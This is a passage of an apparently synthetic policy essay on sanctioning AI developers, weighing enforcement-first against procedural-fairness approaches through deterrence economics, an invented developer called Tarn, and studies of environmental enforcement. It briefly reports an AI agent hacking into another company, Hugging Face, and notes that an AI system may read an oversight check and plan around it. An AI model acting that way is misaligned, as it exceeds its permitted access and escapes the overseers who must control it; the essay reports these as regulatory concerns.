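# Enforcement-First and Procedural-Fairness Approaches to Sanctioning AI Developers

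## How AI developers are sanctioned, and two approaches to doing it

Governments can fine, sue, blacklist or prosecute the companies that build advanced AI models. An authority considering such action usually suspects more than it can prove. It can act at once on partial evidence and listen to the company afterwards, or it can first tell the company what it suspects, show it the evidence and hear its answer. Acting at once risks a wrongful sanction, meaning a sanction on a company that had complied, while hearing the company first may let a breach continue and cause harm that the authority could have prevented.

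Lawmakers and policy writers tend to favor one of two approaches to sanctioning AI developers, both of which are much older than AI. Under the enforcement-first approach, sanctions should be quick, large and easy to impose, and the firm can make most of its objections afterwards. Under the procedural-fairness approach, clear rules, notice, a hearing and proof should come before any sanction.

### The sanctions and who imposes them

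A sanction is any burden that a public authority imposes for a breach of a rule. Five kinds matter for AI developers.

The most familiar sanction is the civil penalty, money that a firm owes the state without a criminal conviction. Sometimes the regulator sets it. In the European Union, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models (models that can do a wide range of tasks, such as those behind chatbots) and can fine their developers itself. For AI systems, national market surveillance authorities may demand documents, evaluate the system and impose fines, as Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026). Florida's attorney general is instead seeking a penalty through the courts. In June 2026 he sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues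 OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), he wants up to $10,000 per violation. The total would depend almost entirely on what a court counts as one violation.

A court order tells a firm to do something or to stop doing it. Florida is also seeking an order that would stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 after one of its AI agents hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Lawyers call the surrender of profits disgorgement, which in principle takes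 only what the firm gained, whereas a penalty can take more.

A market ban keeps a model or product off sale. The Commission can impose one on a general-purpose model by its own decision. The idea also appears in US proposals for an AI counterpart to FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American securities brokers, which can investigate, judge, fine and expel its members. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points out that if federal law made membership a condition of releasing certain models, the body's decision on expulsion could determine whether a company may sell its product at all.

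A government can sanction an AI developer as a customer, by excluding it from government contracts. In the United States, an agency official can do this without a judge. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4* (2026), the official can suspend a contractor for the length of an investigation or debar it, generally for no more than three years, and either step normally applies throughout the executive branch. Officially, exclusion protects the government and is "not for purposes of punishment", but it counts as a sanction because it follows from misconduct, and the excluded firm may see little difference. The Pentagon used separate supply-chain powers to exclude the AI company Anthropic, and a federal appeals court upheld that exclusion by two votes to one in September 2026, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

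The last kind is criminal conviction, which needs a prosecutor to bring the charge and a court to convict. AI developers can be hard to convict because there may be no single person in the company who intended or foresaw what an AI agent did. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes that a court could instead infer recklessness (knowingly running a risk) from the company's poor safety culture, lack of safety standards and lack of any process for testing the product. Legislatures would have to change the law first.

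Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test and study advanced models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that none of the institutes it surveyed, including Britain's and Japan's, has enforcement powers. So the officials who know a model best will often have to persuade another authority to act.

### Five questions

An authority can impose most of these sanctions quickly or slowly, and on strong or weak evidence. The two approaches differ on five questions.

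1. Does the hearing come before or after the sanction?
2. Must the authority prove fault, and to what standard?
3. Was the rule clear in advance?
4. May the firm correct the breach?
5. How severe is the sanction?

American procurement law uses both approaches to timing, imposing some sanctions before the contractor can respond and others after. An official who suspends a contractor tells it immediately, and the contractor then has 30 days to argue against a suspension already in force. An official who wants to debar a contractor must send a notice with reasons and allow 30 days for a reply before deciding. But agencies may not give new contracts to a firm that an official has proposed to debar, unless the agency head finds a compelling reason, so the restriction on new contracts begins with the notice.

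To sanction a firm, an authority may have to prove fault, meaning that the firm intended the breach or was careless, and it must prove the facts to a required level of certainty. Under strict liability, it needs to show only that the breach happened. Legislators often choose strict liability for regulatory offences, which are breaches of rules against risky conduct that the state can punish even if no harm followed. The required level of certainty varies with the sanction. To suspend a contractor, an official needs only "adequate evidence", and an indictment is enough. To debar a contractor without a conviction or civil judgment, the official needs a preponderance of the evidence, which means that the misconduct is more likely than not. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. An enforcement-first system requires no proof of fault and accepts something like adequate evidence.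 A procedural-fairness system requires proof of at least carelessness, and facts that would stand up before a judge.

Almost everyone agrees that the state may not invent a rule after the event, but people disagree about how specific the earlier rule has to be. *Two Models of the Criminal Process* (1964), Packer's classic study of speed and fairness in criminal justice, assumed general agreement that lawmakers must define a crime before anyone tries to catch the criminals. Bonta's case against OpenAI rests on public nuisance and on California's Unfair Competition Law, as Barmann reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026). Both are broad enough to cover conduct that no legislator had in mind. Bonta sees no difficulty in this, saying that the law forbids people to build or test dangerous things without proper safeguards, whether the product is a car or a toy. A developer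 might reply that engineers know roughly what a safe toy is, but nobody has yet settled what a safe test of an AI agent is. Congress has a comprehensive AI bill before it but has not passed it.

Some laws give a firm a cure period, in which it can correct a breach and avoid a penalty. Others leave correction to the official's judgement. In the United States, an official deciding whether to debar a contractor should consider whether it reported the problem itself, investigated fully, disciplined those responsible and put remedies in place. The official may consider these factors when deciding on suspension, but need not. Regulators can also soften a strict rule without changing its text. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how this happens with rules that require an outcome regardless of effort. The regulator publishes guidance on how to achieve the outcome, and its enforcement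 policy states or implies that a firm that followed the guidance will only have to correct the failure. In practice, the firm's duty then becomes something like due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of an absolute obligation.

Severity differs from the other four because it affects how much they matter. Many people would accept strict liability and a late hearing for a parking fine, but neither for a ban that might close a company. Defenders of enforcement-first want the sanction to be large from the first breach, so that no firm can treat it as a cost of doing business. Defenders of procedural fairness want the sanction to fit the seriousness of the breach, with more procedure as the possible sanction gets more severe.

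### One breach under each approach

Suppose a law requires developers to test, before release, whether each new model can break into computer systems, and to take "adequate" precautions if it can. An invented developer, Tarn, releases a model in March. Two weeks later, a former employee sends the regulator an internal message in which an engineer complains that the model was released without the hacking tests, and the regulator has no other evidence.

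An enforcement-first regulator orders Tarn to withdraw the model within 48 hours and fines it $50 million the same week. The regulator has to show that the message is credible and that Tarn has filed no test report. It does not have to show why the tests are missing or to have said beforehand which tests it considers adequate. Tarn can run the tests now, but the fine stands. Tarn's lawyers get a hearing in May, and the model stays off the market until then.

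A procedural-fairness regulator writes to Tarn, encloses the message and allows 30 days for a reply. The model stays on sale. At a hearing in June, the regulator has to show that the tests probably did not take place and that Tarn was at least careless. It also has to point to published guidance on which tests count, and if it never published any, the case may well fail. If the case succeeds, Tarn has 60 days to run the tests. The regulator fines Tarn, in proportion to the risk, only if Tarn does not run them in that time.

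Suppose that an outside contractor had run the tests and the engineer didn't know. The enforcement-first regulator has then taken a lawful product off the market for two months, and refunding the fine will not bring back customers who went to a rival. Suppose instead that nobody ran the tests and the model is good at hacking. Under the procedural-fairness regulator, anyone could then use it from March until some time in the summer, and Tarn would pay nothing if it used its 60 days well. In March, neither regulator can tell which case is true. How one judges the two approaches depends on how often such tips are right and how much damage the model could do by June.

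### Labels for analysis

No actual legal system consistently behaves like either of Tarn's regulators. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which since August 2026 has governed how the Commission proceeds against developers of general-purpose models, comes closest to combining the two. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for written observations of up to 50 pages, and hand over every document mentioned in the findings, minus business secrets. Outside lawyers and technical experts engaged by the developer may see nearly all the rest of the file under terms of disclosure. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct in question to impose the fine. These rules reflect the procedural-fairness approach. Yet in urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health,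 safety or other public interests, the Commission may order interim measures (temporary orders made before a breach is finally established) without even opening proceedings. It may keep the model off the market on the basis of a prima facie finding, meaning that the developer appears at first sight to have broken the law. The rules on preliminary findings and access to the file apply to the fine, but for a company that depends on one model, the temporary ban could easily cost more.

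Packer's article is still the best guide to reading such mixtures. He described a Crime Control Model, which he likened to an assembly line, and a Due Process Model, which he likened to an obstacle course, and asked where American practice fell between them. He refused to label the models Good and Bad, warning, "When we polarize, we distort." He also explained that officials in the Crime Control Model presume guilt as a prediction, because most suspects who remain after the early screening are guilty. The presumption of innocence is an instruction to officials to treat the matter as open until a competent tribunal has decided it, whatever they predict. A regulator can therefore be fairly confident that Tarn skipped its tests and still think that it owes Tarn a hearing.

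Neither of Packer's models fully applies to companies. Packer's case for speed rested largely on there being too many suspects to give each a full trial. Regulators deal with few advanced AI developers, so anyone who wants to sanction them quickly has to argue from urgency instead. Packer's case for due process drew on the stigma and loss of liberty that a criminal sentence inflicts on a person. A company cannot go to prison, so the argument for treating it fairly depends more on the risk of mistakes and the danger of unchecked official power.

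### Why environmental and financial law, and where the comparison fails

Sanctions on AI developers are so new that there is little evidence of their effects. Environmental and financial regulators have fined, sued and excluded firms for decades, and their work resembles the AI case in three ways.

The rules are technical, and the products change while they are being regulated. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that governments should therefore regulate large AI companies rather than each model. American regulators already take this approach in financial services and insurance, where risky products also evolve quickly. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), a British research body, chose financial services, carbon emissions and medicines for its own comparison, and complained that debates on AI tend to start from first principles as if nobody had governed a complex technology before.

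Firms also know more about their own operations than regulators do. A factory measures its own discharge, and a bank values its own loans. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives the same imbalance between AI companies and government as one reason the EU requires developers to report serious incidents. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes reducing it by lending laboratory staff to the committees that write audit rules. Packer noted that the police may never learn of what he called victimless crimes, because nobody feels injured and so nobody complains. An untested model that has not yet hurt anyone is hard to detect for a similar reason.

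And the harm falls on outsiders. Neighbours breathe the factory's smoke, and depositors and taxpayers pay for the bank's failure. These people have no contract with the firm in which they could have bargained for more safety, so the threat of a sanction has to put some of that pressure on the firm instead.

Regulating AI differs from environmental regulation in two ways, and the first is the number of firms. Environmental agencies oversee a great many plants, so researchers can compare those that paid a fine with those that did not. Rules for the most advanced AI deliberately reach only a handful of companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold of computing power that is meant to rise over time so that it affects only a small number of systems. A regulator can watch five companies far more closely than five thousand, which should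 make breaches easier to find. But wrongly sanctioning one of the five does much more damage to the market, and average effects across thousands of plants are an unreliable guide to what one very rich laboratory will do.

The second difference is that the standards are unsettled. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills introduced by American state legislators in 2025, of which almost 150 were enacted. Governments also describe the dangers differently. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found four descriptions of loss of control over an AI system. Emirati ethics documents address machines that hurt or deceive people on their own; the Australian state of New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a real-time kill switch; India wants a human to approve critical actions; and the EU's code of practice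 requires the developer, in some circumstances, not to proceed. A plant manager whose permit sets a numerical limit can check a meter, but an AI developer often has no such limit to check against, so whether the rule was clear in advance is a harder question for AI than for most pollution.

Some writers think the comparison has a deeper flaw. Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, holds that the difficulty of verifying what developers are doing makes enforcement at the AI frontier fundamentally different from earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds that older oversight mechanisms dealt with risks that moved more slowly, stayed within one country, and could be described in advance and mostly undone, whereas an AI system may read the check and plan around it. If they are right, the record of environmental and financial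 enforcement probably understates the harm done by waiting for a hearing. Unsettled standards, however, are a reason to hold the hearing first, because a regulator that cannot say exactly what the rule requires is more likely to punish a firm that complied.

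## How penalties deter: size, detection and error

Economists first asked how large a penalty must be, and how often an authority must impose it, to make a firm obey a rule. Only later did they ask how wrongful sanctions affect deterrence. Most of them start from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumed that lawbreakers have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in their costs and benefits. His reasoning is the main economic argument for enforcement-first.

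1. A firm breaks a rule when its gain, G, is greater than the expected penalty. The expected penalty is the fine, F, multiplied by the probability, p, that the firm has to pay it. So the firm breaks the rule if G > pF.
2. Only the product pF matters. A 1% chance of a $100 million fine deters as well as a 10% chance of a $10 million fine.
3. Raising p is expensive, because the authority needs inspectors, engineers and lawyers. Raising F costs almost nothing, because a fine only moves money from the firm to the state.
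4. So an authority can save money, and deter just as well, by catching fewer firms and fining them more.

Becker concluded from this that if firms are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about the average outcome and not about how widely outcomes vary, the cheapest policy is to push p almost to zero and make F as large as it needs to be. This is attractive for policing AI developers because people who can tell whether a laboratory really ran its hacking tests are scarce and expensive, while writing a larger penalty into a statute costs little.

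Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, would gain $40 million by skipping its hacking tests and releasing its model ahead of a rival. If it skips them, it has a 20% chance of paying a $300 million fine. The expected penalty of $60 million exceeds the gain, so Tarn runs the tests.

### How large, how soon and for what

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) argues that if the authority always catches the offender, the fine should equal the harm, so that a firm breaks the rule only when it gains more than others lose. If the authority catches one offender in ten, the fine should be ten times the harm.

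They also show why an authority might punish a dangerous act before any harm occurs. A company stores chemicals in a substandard tank, which has a 10% chance of rupturing and would then do $10 million of damage. The state can charge the company $10 million after a rupture, or $1 million for using the tank at all. Both penalties deter equally if the company can pay them, but a company that could not pay $10 million may be able to pay $1 million. This is the economic case for regulatory offences. An authority that fines Tarn for skipping its tests can act before a hack occurs, and does not depend on Tarn being able to pay for the damage a hack would cause.

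The model also lends some support to strict liability. Under strict liability, the authority needs to know only the harm, whereas to judge fault it must also know what compliance would have cost the firm. Strict liability also reaches conduct that an inspector cannot see. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a scrubber, a device that cleans factory smoke. An inspector can easily check that the factory has installed one, but not that anybody cleans it properly. A rule that requires hacking tests has the same weakness, since the regulator can more easily check that Tarn filed a report than how hard the testers tried.

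Becker's formula leaves out timing, but delay weakens a fine. If Tarn can earn 10% a year on its money and expects to pay the $300 million five years after the breach, the fine is worth about $186 million on the day Tarn decides. The expected penalty drops from $60 million to about $37 million, and skipping the tests becomes profitable. An authority could offset the delay by charging interest, so this is as much a reason to charge interest as to act quickly.

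### Why the fine cannot simply grow

A company cannot pay more than it has. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, imagined a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime. If its chance of getting caught were 8%, it would take a fine of at least $12.5 million to deter it, which is more than the company is worth. It might borrow a little, but few banks want to lend to a newly convicted company. Coffee called this problem the deterrence trap.

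The deterrence trap arises sooner when the probability of detection (p) is low, and Coffee expected it to be low for safety breaches. Price-fixing takes several firms, so many people know about it and any of them may talk. Knowledge of a safety breach can stay inside one firm, and the victims may never learn what exposed them to danger.

The richest AI developers can pay far more than $300 million. But a small developer may quickly reach the limit of what it can pay, and almost any developer would reach it if the fine had to match a catastrophe. Suppose a model could do $100 billion of damage and the authority catches one breach in ten. The matching fine is $1 trillion. Fining the developer for the skipped test instead of the damage makes the fine smaller, but requires an estimate of how likely the damage was. Polinsky and Shavell concede that this can be hard, and for a new kind of AI system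 the estimate may be little better than guesswork.

Large fines for every breach can also remove the incentive to avoid worse ones. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, observed that a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take $5,000. Economists call the deterrent effect of the extra punishment for a worse crime marginal deterrence. Suppose Tarn faces the same $300 million fine whether it files its test report late, skips the tests or forges the report. Once the report is late, forging it adds nothing to the fine and may well reduce the chance of paying it. This is a direct argument against making the sanction large from the first breach. *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) presents a model in which expected penalties for the less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm does, and the law should permit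 some very minor acts altogether.

The formula also treats the firm as one person, but a manager decides whether to break the law and the company pays the fine. Coffee gave the example of a crime with a 40% risk of detection. That risk is far too high for the company, but a middle manager has a 50% chance of dismissal if he obeys the law and misses his profit target, so he commits the crime. Economists reply that a company facing a large enough fine will police its own managers. Coffee doubted this, because managers can hide things from their employer as well as from the state, and because a company too poor to pay the fine has little reason to monitor them.

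It is unclear how far this applies to AI developers. Coffee was describing companies with many divisions, where headquarters watched the profits and left operations to the divisions. The top executives of an AI laboratory probably decide whether to release a flagship model. But Coffee also described engineers so devoted to a project that they suppress bad safety findings, which seems as possible in an AI laboratory as in a car company. He proposed pursuing the company and the individual together, as Florida is doing by suing both OpenAI and Altman.

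Even the claim that only the expected penalty, pF, matters is doubtful. Becker reported a common view among judges that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In his model, this can be true only if offenders like risk. Coffee cited role-playing experiments in which business people took riskier decisions in small groups than alone, although he suspected that the groups were simply more optimistic. If the people who run AI laboratories like risk, a regulator would do better to spend money on detection than to raise the fine. Becker also warned that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high, in which case raising F lowers p.

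### When compliance does not protect the firm

In the argument so far, only guilty firms pay. The economist Ivan Png dropped this assumption in 1986, and Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, set out his result in a few lines. Let q be the probability that the authority sanctions a firm that complied. Tarn then compares two outcomes:

- if it skips the tests, it expects G − pF;
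- if it runs the tests, it expects −qF.

Skipping is better when G − pF > −qF, which rearranges to

G > (p − q)F.

The penalty therefore deters Tarn to the extent that complying lowers its chance of paying. For this reason, convicting innocent people encourages crime, as Stigler had already noticed.

If q is 0.10 and everything else stays the same, complying lowers Tarn's expected penalty by (p − q)F, or 0.10 × $300 million = $30 million. Tarn gains $40 million by skipping the tests, so it does better by breaking the rule. A regulator that looked only at pF would think the $60 million expected penalty was enough to deter Tarn. But Tarn expects to lose $20 million if it breaks the rule and $30 million if it keeps it.

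The regulator can still impose a larger fine. Any fine above $400 million would make Tarn comply, but Tarn would then expect to lose more than $40 million even though it had done nothing wrong, and it might reasonably decide to stop building such models. If p and q are equal, no fine will deter violations, however large. Polinsky and Shavell find that when the chance of detection is fixed, the fine should be higher if mistakes occur. If firms dislike risk, however, mistakes can justify a much lower fine, because compliant firms usually outnumber offenders and all of them risk being fined.

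On Png's assumptions, a wrongful sanction and a wrongful acquittal weaken deterrence equally. Rizzolli and Stanca show that if people are risk-averse, the wrongful sanction weakens it more. In their two laboratory experiments, participants chose whether to steal from one another under different probabilities of each mistake. Both mistakes led to more theft, and wrongful punishment had the larger effect. The difference disappeared when the experimenters held the expected benefit of stealing constant, so ordinary risk aversion seems to explain it. Participants in a theft game are very different from the board of an AI company. A rich AI company may be nearly indifferent to a risk that would frighten a start-up, which suggests that wrongful sanctions weaken deterrence most among small firms.

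The value of q hardly matters when obeying the law leaves nothing to investigate. Lando (2002), in *When is the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard Optimal?*, gives the example of murder: if a would-be murderer decides not to kill, there is no body and no investigation, so he need not fear a wrongful conviction for that murder. Mistakes weaken deterrence only where the authority may investigate somebody who did nothing wrong. Lando's examples are speeding and careless driving, where an accident can happen to a careful driver. AI rules mostly resemble the driving cases. A regulator may inspect test records at a developer that ran every test, and an AI agent may break into another company's systems although its developer took every precaution then known.

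Rizzolli and Stanca also report an objection by the economist Isaac Ehrlich that a wrongful sanction may deter other would-be offenders as much as a deserved one if they cannot tell it was wrongful. That may be right for a single case, but it becomes less plausible as compliant firms see other compliant firms punished.

### Which safeguards help

A notice, a hearing or a higher standard of proof will usually lower q, and it will often lower p as well, since guilty firms can use the same protections. If safeguards cut Tarn's q from 0.10 to 0.02 and its p from 0.20 to 0.17, the difference between p and q rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the fine is worth $45 million as a deterrent, and Tarn runs the tests. If the same safeguards instead cut p to 0.12, the difference stays at 0.10, the fine is worth $30 million as a deterrent, and Tarn skips the tests, as it did without the safeguards.

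Safeguards strengthen deterrence if they lower q by more than they lower p, and weaken it if they lower p by more. If safeguards cut q by eight percentage points to 0.02, Tarn still complies as long as p stays above about 0.153, which means p can fall by almost five points.

This is a reason to look at safeguards one at a time. Letting the firm reply is likely to help, because an innocent Tarn can end the case by sending in the contractor's test report, which a guilty Tarn would not have. Letting the firm's technical experts see the file, as the European Commission's rules do, should help in much the same way. Requiring proof of carelessness is riskier, because the evidence lies inside the firm and a guilty firm has every reason not to volunteer it. Advance notice could help or hurt, since it gives an innocent firm time to find its records and a guilty one time to alter them.

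Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*, treated greater accuracy as reducing both kinds of mistake, which would raise p and lower q. But Mungan, Obidzinski and Oytana (2020), in *Accuracy and Preferences for Legal Error*, note that an authority with better evidence may also change how much evidence it demands, which may make one kind of mistake more common.

They describe the standard of proof as a choice of position on a curve. As the authority accepts weaker evidence, it becomes more likely to sanction both guilty firms (p) and innocent ones (q). At first, each extra percentage point of q brings several extra points of p, but later it brings less than one. Deterrence is greatest where one more point of q brings exactly one more point of p. Requiring stronger evidence therefore improves deterrence if the authority has gone past that position and weakens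 it if the authority has not reached it. Much of the disagreement between the two approaches could be about where a given regulator stands on this curve. There have been too few cases against AI developers to estimate p or q, so nobody knows where their regulators stand.

Lando's paper gives the rule for finding that point. To deter as much as possible, the authority should impose the sanction whenever the evidence is more likely to turn up after a breach than after compliance, however likely a breach was to begin with. Suppose a message like the engineer's about Tarn would surface in 30% of cases where a developer skipped the tests and in 5% of cases where it ran them, and only one developer in a hundred skips them. The chance that Tarn is guilty is then about 6%. Under Lando's rule, the authority should still fine Tarn, because fining on such evidence adds far more to the expected cost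 of skipping tests than to the expected cost of running them.

This rule is best only if fairness doesn't matter, firms are risk-neutral and sanctions cause society no loss. Lando says the authority should demand stronger evidence when any of these conditions fails. The last condition matters most for the kinds of sanction that AI developers face. A fine transfers money, but under a market ban customers lose a product and nobody receives what the developer loses. Becker's case for severe and rare punishment depends on fines causing society little loss, so it does not carry over to bans. Polinsky and Shavell reach a similar result for prison, which is also costly to impose. They find that a fault rule works better than strict liability for prison sentences, because if the authority makes no mistakes, people comply and nobody has to serve the sentence.

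### Reputation, legitimacy and harm that cannot be undone

A sanctioned firm may lose customers, staff and investors as well as paying the fine. Coffee thought that stigma weighs less on a company than on a person, but a developer whose customers must trust its product could easily lose more from stigma than from the fine. If the public cannot tell deserved sanctions from mistaken ones, the loss of reputation acts like a larger fine, and some of it falls on compliant firms. If people trust the procedure, a firm that clears its name recovers, and the loss falls mainly on the guilty. A credible hearing could therefore make reputational loss a better deterrent.

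The model also leaves out people who obey a rule because they think they ought to. Stigler listed lost confidence in enforcement among the harms of convicting the innocent. Rizzolli and Stanca likewise suggested that wrongful punishment may weaken the law as a guide to conduct. Their experiments found no significant effect of this kind, but anonymous theft in a laboratory may not be the best test of it.

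The most serious omission for AI is harm that no later payment can repair. Becker's model treats harm as a sum of money, so a large enough gain can justify causing it. Few people would accept this about an AI model that helps somebody shut down a hospital's computers. Fines also prevent harm only if the developer fears them beforehand. If Tarn sincerely believes that its model is harmless, or badly underestimates p, the threat of a $300 million fine will not deter it, and collecting the money afterwards will not undo the damage to the hospital. An order that keeps the model off the market works even on a developer that no fine could deter.

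## Deterrence in environmental and financial enforcement

Economists have tested deterrence on polluters and financial firms by measuring how these firms behaved after an inspection or a fine. They separate specific deterrence, the effect of an inspection or sanction on the firm that receives it, from general deterrence, its effect on other firms. A regulator with a small staff depends on general deterrence because it cannot repeatedly inspect every firm.

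Both effects are hard to measure. Inspectors go where they expect trouble, so the plants with the most inspections often have the most violations, and a careless comparison would make inspections appear to cause violations. Researchers correct for this with statistical controls or by studying changes in enforcement that were unrelated to the firms' behavior. The best method is to persuade a regulator to choose which firms to inspect at random.

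Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, reviewed the research, most of it from North America. They concluded that inspections and sanctions substantially reduce later violations and also reduce emissions. They had no field experiments by environmental agencies to draw on and called for them.

### What one fine does to other firms

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, estimated general deterrence among American paper mills. They followed 217 large mills under 23 state and federal authorities from 1988 to 1996. A mill's permit limits how much waste it may discharge into the water, and the mill measures its own discharge and reports it every month. The records contain 423 violations and only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000 and ranged from $500 to $600,000.

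Shimshack and Ward estimated each mill's monthly chance of exceeding its limits, based partly on whether the authority had fined that mill, or any mill in its area, during the previous year. One additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of this was general deterrence. The effect common to every mill was a reduction of roughly 64%, and the extra effect on the fined mill raised the total to only 67%. In the second year, the common effect shrank to about 27%.

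Their explanation is that mills do not know how strict their regulator is, since local officials have wide discretion, so they learn from whether neighbors' violations are fined or go unpunished. If that is right, a regulator has to keep issuing fines to maintain deterrence. Shimshack and Ward noted that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had cut its civil enforcement by more than a third over the previous decade. Cuts like that would probably weaken deterrence within a couple of years, as the mills' memory of the last fine faded.

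The two-thirds estimate needs some caution. In an average month, slightly more than 2% of mills were in violation, so the effect amounts to a little over one violation a month for every hundred mills. Only eight of the authorities issued any fines, so the estimate depends heavily on a few cases. The authorities also probably issued fines after bad spells, some of which would have ended anyway. Shimshack and Ward respond that unexplained trouble at a mill faded within about three months, whereas the average fine came more than five months after the violation. This is a reasonable response, but randomly assigned fines would have provided stronger evidence. The study also found that enforcement had no significant effect on the severity of the remaining violations.

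Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, studied specific deterrence with Norway's environmental agency when it began to enforce its rules on hazardous substances in imported goods such as toys and electronics. The agency chose firms to audit at random from about 2,000 that imported such goods from Asia, and carried out 534 audits between 2008 and 2010. It found violations at 41% of the firms it had not audited the year before and 26% of those it had. A visit from an inspector cut the later violation rate by 28 percentage points, and an audit in which the firm filled in the form itself cut it by 12.

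Some of this improvement may reflect firms getting better at filling out forms. About four in five audits were forms, so a firm's second audit was often a form too, and by then it may have learned which answers cause trouble. Telle got nearly the same estimate after controlling for the type of the second audit, but that does not fully remove the worry. The agency also did not record how serious each violation was.

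The mills seem to have learned from their neighbors' fines and the importers from their own audits, possibly because the mills already knew more about the rules. A large paper mill knows its permit well and can easily find out what happened to the mill upriver, while a toy importer may never have heard of the rule until an inspector explained it. The largest AI developers are more like the mills in this respect, because they have lawyers and watch one another closely.

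### Inspections with nothing behind them

More inspections do not always reduce pollution much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Nearly all plants there had installed the required equipment to clean their emissions, but many did not run it. The experiment roughly doubled how often inspectors visited randomly chosen plants. Total pollution fell only slightly, and most of that drop came from plants just above the legal limit moving to just below it.

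*More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights, gives two reasons why extra inspections did little to reduce pollution. The regulator could punish harshly, even by closing a plant, but it punished only plants far over the limit, so an average plant could expect no penalty even if an inspector came every day. The regulator also had a good idea of who the worst polluters were. The extra inspections found many more plants above the limit or twice the limit, but no more above five or ten times the limit, because inspectors were already visiting those.

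When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it sent inspectors to half of them less than once a year and to the ones it thought dirtiest as many as ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these chosen inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. The estimate comes from a simulation based on their experiment, so it is less certain than the experimental result. It supports giving inspectors discretion over where to look, which a defender of procedural fairness can accept because it does not let officials punish anyone without a hearing.

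The Indian system resembles the rare but severe punishment that Becker recommended, and it worked badly. The researchers compare it to impounding the car of one speeding driver in a hundred. They recommend better measurement and milder, more certain penalties.

Telle's experiment also found no clear evidence that announcing more audits deters violations. Before the audits began, the Norwegian agency sent letters to randomly chosen importers, telling them that it would audit many more firms and reminding them of their legal duties. It later found violations at 41% of the firms that received the letter and 33% of those that did not, a difference small enough to be chance. Telle cites a Danish tax experiment in which letters telling people their chance of an audit had risen to 50% or 100% also had a surprisingly small effect.

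Telle suspects that the agency's habit of warning firms first is to blame. When it found a violation, it normally sent a letter with a deadline and imposed a sanction only if the firm failed to respond. A firm that expects a second chance loses nothing by waiting until somebody catches it, and has little reason to learn the rules before then. A cure period could have the same effect on Tarn, which would have no reason to run its hacking tests until the regulator asked about them. This is a serious point in favor of the enforcement-first approach, but it isn't proof, because Telle could not tell whether the firms had read the letter or believed it.

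Shimshack and Ward's study of mills supports the same conclusion. Besides the 24 fines, the authorities issued 44 formal orders and notices that required no payment, and these had no detectable effect on compliance at the mills that received them or at other mills.

### Who does the measuring

Most of these figures are self-reported by firms. If a fine frightened the mills into falsifying their reports, the data would show an improvement that never happened. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported worse figures in months when an inspector was present and found no significant difference. They add that an employee can go to jail for filing a false report, whereas the company pays the fine for a discharge.

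The Norwegian importers were less reliable. The agency used the same form for both kinds of audit, which differed only in who filled it in. Inspectors found violations at 54% of the firms they visited, but only 30% of the firms that completed the form themselves disclosed any. Because firms were randomly assigned to one audit or the other, the true rates should have been about equal. Some firms may have been ignorant of the rules rather than dishonest, but a regulator that relied on self-completed forms would have missed the undisclosed violations either way.

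Hiring outside auditors does not necessarily produce accurate measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in India, where auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. When the researchers changed the auditors' incentives, the auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. An AI law that relies on outside auditors will need to settle who chooses them, who pays them and whether anybody checks their work.

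Firms can also obey a rule without doing less harm. *Effects of inspections on plants' regulatory and environmental performance*, Telle's study of energy-intensive factories in Norway, found that a greater likelihood of inspection was associated with fewer violations but not with lower emissions. Gray and Shimshack, by contrast, conclude that enforcement usually reduces both. The gap between compliance and harm may well be wider for a rule that requires hacking tests, since a filed report does not show how good the tests were.

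### The same rules under a weaker regulator

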